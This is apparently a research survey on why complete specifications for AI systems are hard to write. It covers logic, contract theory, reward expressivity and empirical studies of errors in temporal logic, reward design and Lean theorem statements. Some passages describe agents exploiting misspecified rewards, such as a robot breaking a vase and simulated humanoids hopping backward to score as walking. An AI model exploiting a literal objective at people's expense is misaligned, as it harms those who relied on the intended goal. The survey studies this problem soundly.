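A specification is fully complete if it rejects everything the operators would reject, for any reason, in the world where they use the result. This is the sense of completeness that matters for an AI without human models.

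An input-output complete specification can be far from fully complete. Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts its surgical waiting list by urgency. One program sorts the list correctly but takes a year. Another sorts it in a second but also posts the patients' names on a public website. Both meet the specification, but the hospital would accept neither. Its programmers can easily add a time limit and a ban on network access. But perhaps the hospital should not sort by urgency alone, because patients with minor conditions could wait forever. No condition on the sorting program expresses that objection, because the objection is to the task itself.

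A model-complete specification has a similar limit. An engineer can add a variable for the habitats that the transit objective omits. But to reach full completeness, the engineer would need to know that the model contains every variable that matters to anyone the operators care about. No calculation inside the model can show this, because such a calculation uses only the variables already there.

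Programmers therefore regularly write specifications that are complete in the narrow senses. The arguments that nobody can write a fully complete specification come from logic, economics and reinforcement learning, and they differ in how much they prove.

### The frame and qualification problems

From about 1960, AI researchers tried to give machines common sense by writing it down in logic. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, proposed a program that would store its knowledge as logical sentences and deduce from them what to do.

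Simple examples turned out to need surprisingly many sentences. Suppose a man has a telephone and a phone book, looks up a friend's number and dials it. If the friend is at home, a reader concludes at once that they will talk. The logic did not support this conclusion, because the premises did not guarantee that the man would still have his telephone after looking up the number. Someone had to add a sentence for each fact that each action leaves unchanged. With 50 actions and 200 facts, that could mean 10,000 sentences. Researchers call this the frame problem.

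The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to succeed. McCarthy's *Circumscription* gives the example of crossing a river by rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. However many such conditions a specification lists, a reader can think of another.

Both problems reappear when the sentences describe what people want. "Move these boxes" needs a list of everything that must not change, and "Deliver on Tuesday" needs a list of every circumstance that would excuse a delay.

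McCarthy's answer was a form of reasoning called circumscription, in which a program assumes that the exceptions it can find are the only ones. If none of its facts would prevent the use of the boat, it concludes that nothing does. If someone then adds that the boat has a leak, it withdraws the conclusion. *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1984) extended the method to the frame problem by having the program assume that as little as possible is abnormal. The program then assumes that things stay as they were unless it has a reason to think otherwise. With defaults like these, a finite list can be enough.

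But the conclusions rest on the conjecture that the stated facts include everything relevant, as McCarthy acknowledged. A machine can test some such conjectures, for example by inspecting the boat for leaks. Inspecting a vase, however, will not reveal whether its owner would mind losing it.

Modern machine learning removes much of the factual work that made the frame problem look hopeless, because a system trained on physical data does not need anyone to write down that telephones stay put when their owners read. An AI without human models would benefit from this as much as any other system, but its operators would still have to list the changes that people would object to. A default of leaving everything else alone works for moving boxes, but a new railway alters thousands of things, most of them acceptably, so operators would have to write out which alterations they permit.

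The right default can also depend on what the person asking wants, so two people who use the same words may need different defaults. In an old puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone solving the puzzle is meant to assume that there is no bridge, but real travelers would want their adviser to ask about one first.

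### Incomplete contracts

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar difficulty in agreements between people. A complete contingent contract specifies what each party must do and receive in every possible state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such contracts with the reward functions that developers write for AI systems. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for 200 dollars is incomplete because it leaves out exceptions that the parties intend, such as a hurricane destroying the crop or the peas arriving rotten.

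Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found AI counterparts for most of the reasons contracts have gaps. Neither contract drafters nor reward designers can foresee every circumstance, and thinking through unlikely cases takes time and money. Some contract conditions are too hard to describe or check, much as there are goals that engineers don't know how to put into a reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable."

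*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models and calls complete contracts practically infeasible, partly because there are too many possible outputs to specify a reward for each. This reason is weak because the one-line specification for sorting covers infinitely many outputs. The number of cases matters only when no short rule captures what people want.

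Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also explain why people manage so well with incomplete contracts. In their example, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. Its developers trained it in an empty room, but now a vase of water stands in its path. Its reward doesn't depend on the vase, so it knocks the vase over. A person whose contract pays only for boxes would walk around it, because human contracts contain implied terms. A worker who broke the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job, damage their reputation or feel ashamed. Courts and shared norms supply these terms, and both parties know in advance that they will, so they are willing to sign a contract with gaps.

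Nothing fills the gaps in the goal of an AI that has no model of people. A threat of damages or dismissal has no effect on a system whose objective contains neither. The AI also cannot avoid what the community would condemn, because predicting condemnation requires a model of what people approve of. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need systems that can read and predict a community's norms. If so, building AI without human models, the approach Kumar and Garrabrant described a year later, cannot be a robust solution on its own.

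A general rule such as "change as little as possible" does not replace that ability. If the boxes contain equipment that doctors urgently need, nobody cares about the vase. But if the patients believe that breaking the vase will anger the gods, they may care more about it than about the equipment. The right action depends on what people believe, which the AI cannot learn by inspecting the room.

One reply is that ordinary contracts are weak evidence about how complete a written agreement could be, because the people who draft them know that courts can fill gaps. They stop writing when another clause would cost more than it is worth. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, or want a judge with better information to decide. A party may also leave out a risk to avoid revealing what it knows, though this motive hardly applies to operators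 writing a task for a machine. Operators who knew that nothing would fill the gaps, and who had a billion-dollar project at stake, would write far more than the parties to a sale of peas. Experiments would be needed to find out how close they could come to a complete specification.

Other proposals leave the gaps in place and try to limit the damage. Operators can plan to revise a specification after seeing the results, as parties to a contract plan to renegotiate, but this works only if they see the results before the harm is done. They can also weaken the incentives. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test scores, because teachers who earn more for high scores will neglect skills that are hard to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest the same approach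 for self-driving cars. Designers can reward arriving quickly much more easily than accommodating other drivers, so it may be better to reward speed less than they could. This reduces the harm from the omission without repairing it, and it gives up some speed.

### What a reward can express

Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, by giving it numerical rewards. Many researchers in the field work from Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is that any goal can be well described as maximizing the expected total of these rewards. If the hypothesis is false, some goals cannot be completely specified in this form.

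*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. These rewards depend only on the current situation and action, not on what happened earlier. One such task is for an agent on a grid to keep moving in the same direction, whichever it chooses. A reward for moving north from a square is the same whether the agent has been going north or east, so it cannot favor keeping the same direction.

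Suppose an agent passes through two doors and can open each door with a red or a blue key, and the task is to use each key once. Let r be the reward for using red at the second door and b the reward for using blue there. Red then blue must score higher than red then red, which requires b > r. Blue then red must score higher than blue then blue, which requires r > b. No numbers satisfy both conditions, so rewards that depend only on the current door and key cannot specify this task.

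Such tasks are common even in tiny environments. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each a set of acceptable behaviors, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. For each task, they looked for a reward that made exactly those behaviors best. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no such reward. The researchers also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. An operator who is unsure where the system will be used may therefore be unable to write one reward that suits every environment it might face.

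The same paper contains part of the reply. For any finite environment, its algorithms efficiently find a Markov reward for a task if one exists and report when none does. In that case, an operator can choose another form of specification.

The limit disappears if the reward can depend on the past. In the two-door task, rewarding the agent at the second door for using a different key is enough. Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out the general conditions in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). If someone's preferences over possible histories satisfy the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's utility theory, a utility function represents them, and the reward for each step can be the change in utility it brings, given everything that came before. Computing such a reward may require a complete record of the past.

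Markov rewards need a fifth axiom. Roughly, adding the same first step to two histories may shrink the difference between them but must not reverse it. The two-door task violates this axiom because the better second key, red or blue, is whichever one was not chosen first.

These impossibility results show the limits of one notation. Abel and colleagues list alternatives, such as temporal logic, which can state conditions on whole sequences of events. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) also notes that a fixed rule for what to do in each state can always be expressed as a Markov reward that gives 1 for the prescribed action and -1 for any other. But whoever wrote such a rule would already have to know the right action in every state, and so would have little need for the AI.

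The axioms themselves raise a deeper difficulty, because one of them, confusingly also called completeness, requires the person to prefer one of any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference, and cite work on whether anyone can compare virtues such as justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can encode only goals in which all outcomes are comparable and share a common measure. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines three classes of task that are difficult for Markov rewards: those with several objectives, those in which risk matters, and those that concern what is possible, such as always keeping a way back to the start.

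A city council may never have decided how many hours of travel are worth a death. In that case, it has no intent on that point for a specification to match, and whoever writes the objective makes the decision for the council. An AI with an excellent model of the councilors would face the same difficulty, but it could discover that they disagree and ask them.

### Ambiguity and the halting problem

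The broadest impossibility result concerns autoformalization, in which AI translates ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) proved in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem is to decide whether any given computer program will ever stop, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do this.

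Their example is a textbook whose author has a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one polynomial and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the definition assumes that such an n exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, r is undefined and the remark doesn't refer to any number. A faithful translator should then refuse to translate it.

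To do so, the translator must find out whether there is a number n without a solution. For any given n, a search will eventually find a solution if there is one, but may never end if there is none. Research on Hilbert's tenth problem showed that deciding whether a solution exists is, in general, as hard as the halting problem. With an imaginary oracle that answers every halting question, the translator could ask about 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop at the first number without a solution. But if every number has a solution, it would never stop asking.

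Bastounis and colleagues proved that no method avoids this once the equations may have nine or more unknowns besides n. They then added more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition. Each layer makes the problem harder, and the number of layers is unlimited, so a translator with an oracle for any fixed level still cannot decide some cases.

Lean does not catch the error. The equation x + y − n = 0 has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so the number the textbook defines does not exist. Lean's library function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts the proof because the formal statement is true, even though the textbook's definition fails.

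The theorem rules out a translator that always answers, either with a faithful translation or with the verdict that none is possible, and is never wrong for any polynomial on the list. The list is infinite, and some of its polynomials encode the behavior of arbitrary programs. The theorem does not rule out a translator that may answer "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues accept that a reliable system would have to do this in many cases. It also does not rule out a translator that only has to handle the texts people actually write, where an author who defines a smallest number usually has an argument that one exists. Similarly, Turing proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts, yet programmers routinely prove that their sorting programs do.

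The theorem is also ambiguous only in an unusual sense. The textbook's sentence has a clear meaning, but the reader lacks a mathematical fact that the author may not know either. A translator could keep the assumption visible by writing "if such an n exists, then the identity holds," which Lean can check even if no one knows whether n exists. This statement is weaker than the author's, but it leaves the question of whether n exists for a person to answer.

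Computation alone can't resolve most ambiguity in requests. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes that a sentence may not correspond to any single formal concept. It handles this with fuzz testing, which runs many generated inputs, and active learning, in which a system chooses which examples to ask about. "Remove duplicates" could mean keeping one copy of each repeated item or deleting every copy, but a user who sees the outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4 side by side can choose in seconds. An AI with no model of people could find an input on which two formal readings differ, but someone else would have to supply the readings, because they come from the way people use words.

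## How accurately people write and read formal specifications

An operator who knows exactly what they want and forgets nothing still has to write it in a formal language, and somebody has to check that the result matches what the operator meant. A mistake at either step can leave the specification wrong. Researchers have tested people on both steps, mostly with temporal logic, a family of formal languages for describing what happens over time.

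### Checking a specification

Temporal logic adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment, now or later". Suppose a robot starts at home and must fetch a flag without going near a guard. An operator might write:

`G(away from guard) and F(at flag) and F(at home)`

A robot that walks to the flag and stays there satisfies this formula, because it was at home when it started. The operator should have written `F(at flag and F(at home))`, which requires the robot to be at home at some moment after it reaches the flag.

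In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people spot such mistakes. They used signal temporal logic (STL), a version that can also express time limits and numerical measurements. Their 62 participants included members of the public and people from research groups in formal methods, the field that studies mathematical specification and proof. Participants read an explanation of the notation, practiced with feedback, and then judged 30 cases each. Each case showed a specification for a blue team's plans and a grid on which the team had to capture a flag and bring it home, sometimes past stationary red opponents. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plan that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it. They earned 67 cents for each right answer.

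On average they got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33 percent, and answering "valid" every time would score about 50 percent, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants leaned toward judging specifications valid. They were usually right about the valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This habit is bad for validation, since the point of checking a specification is to find the results it wrongly allows.

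Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English. The complexity of the formulas, which had between 17 and 49 symbols, made no significant difference either. Familiarity with formal methods helped only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.28). The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident in their answers, whether those answers were right or wrong.

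The experiment is a fair test of whether ordinary users can check a robot's instructions by reading them, but weaker evidence about whether a trained operator with good tools could. The task was new to everyone, few participants were experts, and researchers in formal methods seldom check formulas by hand. Software could also have done much of the checking by searching for a plan that satisfies the formula and still loses. That software would need a formal definition of winning, which somebody would also have to check. The definition is a line or two from the rules in capture the flag, but for a transit network it would be as long as the specification itself.

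### Writing a specification

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats time as a sequence of steps. Besides G and F, it has the operators X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), at Brown University, began studying how people misunderstand LTL after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and the audience didn't notice, though some of them knew the logic.

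In the first round, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote LTL questions and answered each other's. The researchers then used the questions that exposed the most misunderstandings to test three more groups over the next two years. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. People translated English sentences into formulas and formulas into English, and judged whether a given sequence of lights satisfied a formula.

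| Group | Wrong when writing formulas from English | Wrong when putting formulas into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers who had used or studied LTL (2021) | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud (2022) | 47% | 24% |

People in every group made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them. The most common error was leaving out "always". For example, "whenever the red light is on, the green light is on at the next step" should be written `G(Red implies X(Green))`, where G means "always". Without the G, the formula applies only to the first step. A railway signaling rule with the same omission would apply only at the first moment of operation.

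Many people also thought that "until" lets a system wait forever. `Red U Green` requires the green light to come on eventually, but half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 missed this when translating formulas into English. Some students assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula says otherwise. LTL has no such default, so they ran into the frame problem, which McCarthy's circumscription would have helped with. Some errors came from the English wording. When a question stated that the blue light "will turn on", the researchers meant that it is on now or later. Some students wrote that it is off and then comes on, which the researchers accepted as a reasonable reading.

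These rates probably exaggerate how often people get LTL wrong, because the questions were chosen from ones that had already caused trouble. The participants also could not use software that checks what a formula means, which might have caught some errors. Of the groups tested, the 29 researchers are the closest to trained operators. Most worked in formal methods, yet they got more than a quarter of the writing questions wrong, even though the formulas fit on one line. They were unpaid volunteers answering an anonymous survey, though, and would surely take more care over their own work. All the groups had an easier task than an operator would, because each question stated the intent in a single sentence, while an operator has to work out the intent too.

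### Writing objectives

Engineers who use reinforcement learning state goals as rewards instead of formulas. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent on a very small task. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Its goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

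A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97 percent of the participants wrote more elaborate rewards, usually to help the agent learn, and 53 percent of the final rewards failed to encode the task. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the rewards worked, but only 47 percent worked when they were in opposite corners.

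One participant gave the agent 1 point when it was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, -0.35 when it was only thirsty and -1 when it was both. This ranks the four situations sensibly, but the best strategy under it is to stand at the water and drink forever. For example, if the food is nine steps away, the agent earns 0.3 points for each step there, then 1 for each of about ten steps of eating before it gets thirsty, then loses 1 for each step back to the water. That is about 4 points in 28 steps, while staying at the water earns up to 8 in the same time.

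Most participants (83 percent) designed rewards by ranking how good each situation seemed. Fewer than a third remarked that the agent adds rewards up over time. The instructions stated the goal, so the errors came from turning it into numbers. Part of the explanation is that participants whose agents ranked in the top ten won a bonus, and a reward that speeds up learning can help an agent rank higher even if it distorts the goal. But practitioners have the same incentive. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error, adjusting it until the agent performed well.

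Trial and error also fits a goal to the system used to test it. In a study by Booth and colleagues, 22 participants tried several reward functions before choosing one. For 15 of them, a reward function they had passed over did far better than their choice under at least one of three standard training algorithms. An operator who adjusts a specification until one system behaves well may have to start again after upgrading the system.

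Published research has similar flaws. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied 10 of them in detail. For nine, they could calculate the reward for two trips, one in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. This can happen when a reward function gives points for progress and the points for half a trip exceed the penalty for crashing.

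Knox and colleagues also worked out, for each reward, how often a car could crash before it scored no better than a parked car. Suppose a reward gives 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and -50 for a crash. Five completed trips offset one crash, so a car that crashes on fewer than one trip in six scores better than a parked car. If trips are 10 kilometers long, the crash penalty would have to be about a million for driving to score better only when crashes are rarer than one per million kilometers. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards they studied, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their estimate for legally drunk Americans aged 16 or 17 and still score better than a parked car.

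One of the nine papers was about a racing video game, where crashing matters less. The others described research prototypes, and their researchers had a reason to keep penalties low, because a learning car that loses too much by crashing may learn never to move. The numbers therefore aren't evidence of what a company would write before putting cars on the road, but they do show that researchers can publish a goal that favors a car they would never choose, because nobody worked out what the numbers implied. Many of the rewards also left out things people care about, such as a comfortable ride. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that researchers still paid too little attention to designing rewards for driving, and noted that objective functions in other kinds of driving software have the same limitations.

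Designers of standard benchmarks make these mistakes too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Two simple hand-written programs scored well on its walking and crawling rewards by hopping backward or rocking in place. Nine of the 67 trained robots scored above 75 percent of the maximum, and two researchers judged all nine unnatural. The judgments of two raters from the same team are weak evidence about what counts as natural, but hopping backward plainly isn't what the designers meant by walking.

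### What expert teams leave out

Teams that build formally verified software have far more time than the laboratory participants, who had minutes or hours, and they have tools that check every step of a proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several computers, and its developers had proved the central code correct.

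Researchers found 16 bugs in formally verified distributed systems, including Verdi and Chapar. None was in the protocols, the intricate rules by which the computers agree with each other, although protocol bugs are common in comparable unverified software. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The other 11 were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk, where the developers had made false assumptions. Verdi's developers assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request, and the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. Chapar's developers assumed that the network never loses or repeats a message, but they sent messages by a method that allows both.

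An AI without human models might do better than people on those 11, because it could know technical facts such as whether a network loses messages. IronFleet's specification had a different kind of gap. It did not require the server to recognize repeated requests. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, so if the server doesn't recognize repeats, a customer who asks once to withdraw 50 pounds may lose 100. IronFleet's server did recognize them, but when Fonseca and colleagues turned the feature off by changing seven lines of code, the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they had known about this, and that the property they had proved, linearizability, does not include it as they understand the term. Both groups were experts, and they disagreed about what a standard mathematical property guarantees users.

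Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing specifications by breaking a program on purpose and checking whether it still passes verification. This test exposed the gap in IronFleet's specification only because the developers had built a feature they hadn't specified. An AI that wrote its own server from the same specification would have had no reason to include that feature, so no one could have found the gap by switching the feature off.

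The same results also support the use of written specifications. The three systems contain about 108,000 lines of code and proof, and the search found only two faults in their specifications, one in an example program. Careful experts can come close to a complete specification when their subject already has precise mathematical definitions.

Spacecraft engineers have less mathematics to rely on, but they can ask each other what a requirement means. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 87 safety-related software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, all found during integration and system testing. Nearly half of the safety-related errors that came from failing to recognize a requirement involved a requirement that was missing altogether. Faults in the connections between components came overwhelmingly from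 misunderstandings between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers. Safety-related errors tended to start with inadequate requirements, while other errors more often started in the design.

Lutz cites Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, who lists common assumptions that are often false. Engineers assume that the specification is correct, that they can predict the conditions in which the software will run, and that they can specify the right behavior for every circumstance. Leveson later compared spacecraft accidents and found striking similarities in their organizational causes, which in the *Challenger* disaster included poor communication.

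The pattern continued as spacecraft software grew. Engineers at Lockheed Martin reviewed data from many programs and expected to find a handful of root causes, Jolly (2013) recalled in a presentation, but they found 130. Most came from inadequate understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not from coding errors (NASA, 2013). A more recent NASA technical bulletin advises engineers to make backup software different from the primary software, "especially in requirements and test", because a backup built to the same faulty requirements could fail in the same way.

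Some such failures come from misusing a specification rather than from omitting something. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after ground software supplied thruster data in the wrong units. An interface specification existed, but the software's developers did not use it properly, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, which cited the official investigation. An AI that worked strictly from its specification would not have made this mistake.

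These records can't provide an error rate, because they count failures but not the requirements that engineers got right. The engineers on a spacecraft project share training, a mission and a rough idea of what would count as disaster, and they use this knowledge to fill gaps in documents without noticing. The errors in these studies are the ones that remained anyway. An AI with no model of people would be exposed to the gaps that engineers filled as well. As with contracts, though, engineers who write for colleagues leave some things unsaid on purpose.

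### Whether training and better notation would help

People who favor written specifications can reply, with some support, that most of these participants lacked training and that the notations are needlessly hard. In one of the languages that Greenman and colleagues taught, the operator for "at the next step" was called "after", which students misread. Renaming it "next_state" seemed to help. The researchers whom Greenman and colleagues tested made fewer errors than the students. In earlier experiments with computer scientists trained in Z, another specification language, Rick Vinter and colleagues found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

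Experience did not remove the problem, though. Vinter's participants often fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification mentioned real-world things, as useful engineering specifications nearly always do. In a class on specification, students interpreted Z's symbols correctly 89 percent of the time, but only 63 percent of the time for deliberately incomplete operations. Siu and colleagues think people who check specifications may need to train more like auditors, who practice finding ways to break rules. They also suggest showing checkers example plans alongside each formula.

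Tools that use examples have produced the largest gains so far. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduced a score for how well a reward agrees with a person's ranking of possible behaviors, where 1 means complete agreement. The driving reward discussed earlier gives 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and -50 for a crash. A car that completes 90 percent of its trips and crashes on the rest earns 0.9 × 10 - 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, but most people would prefer the parked car. Ranking a safe trip, this risky car, a parked car and a certain crash involves six pairwise comparisons. The reward matches people's preferences on five and differs on one, so its score is (5 - 1)/6, or 0.67.

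Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the food-and-water task, with and without the score. They picked the better reward 93 percent of the time with the score and 65 percent without it. Six of them did no better than chance without the score.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a second, harder experiment, in which 11 practitioners with advanced degrees set eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them saw which of two landings an expert preferred, in 15 pairs of video clips, and how their own reward scored each landing. Six also saw the agreement score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the other five. Participants adjusted their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it. The groups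 were small and the results within them varied widely, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The researchers chose the eight features and assumed they were sufficient, so participants only had to weigh considerations already listed for them. The agreement score can reveal that a consideration is missing, but only if the examples include two behaviors that differ on it and a person notices the difference. Newer tools that ask users about test cases depend on the choice of examples in the same way.

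Long specifications also need much lower error rates than any of these experiments achieved. If a trained writer gets one clause in 20 wrong, and the errors are independent, a 50-clause specification has only an 8 percent chance of containing no mistake. At one clause in 100, the chance is about 60 percent. Reviewers can improve these odds, but they will help less if they tend to approve what they read, as Siu's participants did.

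Training and notation mainly help people express requirements they already have in mind. Spacecraft teams had plenty of both, and *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that they kept discovering requirements after their software was in use.

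## Formal mathematics, where specifications are easiest to write

Mathematics is the most favorable test of whether people can write complete specifications. Its concepts have exact definitions, the people who write formal statements are usually experts, and a proof assistant checks a proof against the statement exactly as written. A mathematician formalizing a known theorem also knows in advance what the statement should mean, whereas a spacecraft team may not know everything it wants until the software is in use. If experts leave things out even in mathematics, operators with messier goals will probably leave out more.

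Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a small example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Here is an attempt to write it in Lean:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

In words, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring c to be positive would not fix it, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The author has to require both a and b to be positive.

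Writing a false formal statement by mistake does little damage, because nobody can prove it and anyone who tries will soon find out why. It is unsound as a specification, because it rejects every proof of the real theorem. A statement easier than the intended theorem causes more trouble, because a prover can succeed on it without anyone noticing the difference.

### Audits of formal statements

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) describe a careful attempt to get such statements right in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They read all 207 papers published from 2020 to mid-2026 in the *Annals*, a leading journal of pure mathematics, and rated from 1 to 5 how hard it would be to state each paper's main theorem in Lean. Over ten months they wrote 50 of the statements by hand and named the set AnnalsChallenge. They reviewed every statement for wrong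 edge cases, missing hypotheses and misreadings of the paper, and asked a paper's authors when they could not tell what its theorem meant.

They ran AI audits only after that, giving each statement and its paper to Claude Fable 5, then to GPT-5.6 Sol, then to Claude Fable 5 again. The prompt asked for subtle errors and suggested testing special cases and looking for an easy proof or disproof. In 32 of the 50 statements, the models found nothing of mathematical significance. In 11, they found mistakes that the formalizers had made and then missed in their own review. In the other 7, the published theorem was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

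So 22 percent of the 50 statements still contained the formalizers' own errors after a careful human review, and these 50 were the easiest to write. Thirty-six came from the 40 papers rated 1, for which Mathlib already had every definition. The team formalized none of the 74 papers rated 4 or 5. Theorems in fields such as symplectic geometry are often essentially impossible to state until somebody adds the basic concepts to Mathlib.

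The project's team corrected every error before release, and nobody had found another by October 2026. By then, outside teams had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50 statements. Experts can apparently specify a single theorem correctly if they allow time for several rounds of checking.

*Formal Conjectures* is a larger project. Browning and colleagues counted 3,604 formalized statements in it as of 2 October 2026. (Its total of 7,559 also includes tests and other supporting statements.) By that date, its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations, or about one for every seven formalized statements. This ratio is not an error rate, because some statements needed several fixes and others may contain errors that nobody has noticed.

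The maintainers checked a random sample of 100 statements from the collection, excluding open problems, and found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of the 14 differed slightly but were at least as hard to prove as the intended statement. Four were unprovable. Only three were weaker than intended, so a prover could succeed on them without establishing the intended claim. The collection's error rate is probably a little higher than the sample suggests, because 34 of the 100 statements were tests, most of which already have proofs, and a proof tends to reveal a bad statement.

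Weakened statements were much more common in miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, each written in English and Lean, that researchers have long used to compare provers. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the two versions did not match in more than half the problems, and corrected more than 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems were unprovable. In many others, the formalizers had made the task easier by dropping part of the question, adding a helpful assumption, or asking about non-negative numbers when the problem concerned all real numbers.

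Ospanov and colleagues also found that automated checks could miss most translation errors. An AI judge rated 97 percent of one system's translations correct, while people who knew Lean accepted about 66 percent. The models that audited AnnalsChallenge a year later were far stronger and caught errors that experts had overlooked, but the number of errors that both the models and the experts missed is unknown.

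Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched for errors that a program can detect without understanding the mathematics. They ran automated checkers over five collections in 13 versions, about 10,000 problems with many duplicates. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, most of them about arithmetic that works differently in Lean. Lean makes every operation return a value, so 2 divided by 0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. A formula that relies on either operation can change its meaning without any error message.

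Most of those warnings were only reasons to check a statement again. In 398 cases, the software certified a serious fault, such as an unprovable statement or one whose hypotheses contradict each other. Half of the 398 came from a single collection whose files declared statements as axioms, which lets a prover cite the statement it is supposed to prove. The researchers then corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Repairing weakened statements in another collection lowered the provers' scores.

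### Where the errors come from

*Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalizations into three levels by where the fault lies. In a translation error, the written source is accurate and explicit, but the formalizer renders it wrongly. In an underspecified statement, the source is accurate but leaves out a detail that the formal version needs. In a source error, the written problem itself does not express what its author intended. The paper classifies 291 fixes this way, with six types of error across the three levels.

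| Level | Type | What goes wrong | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The formalizer drops a stated hypothesis or misuses a phrase such as "for every" | 140 |
| Translation | Semantic | Lean's version of a concept differs from the one the formalizer has in mind | 103 |
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean groups the symbols in an unexpected way | 9 |
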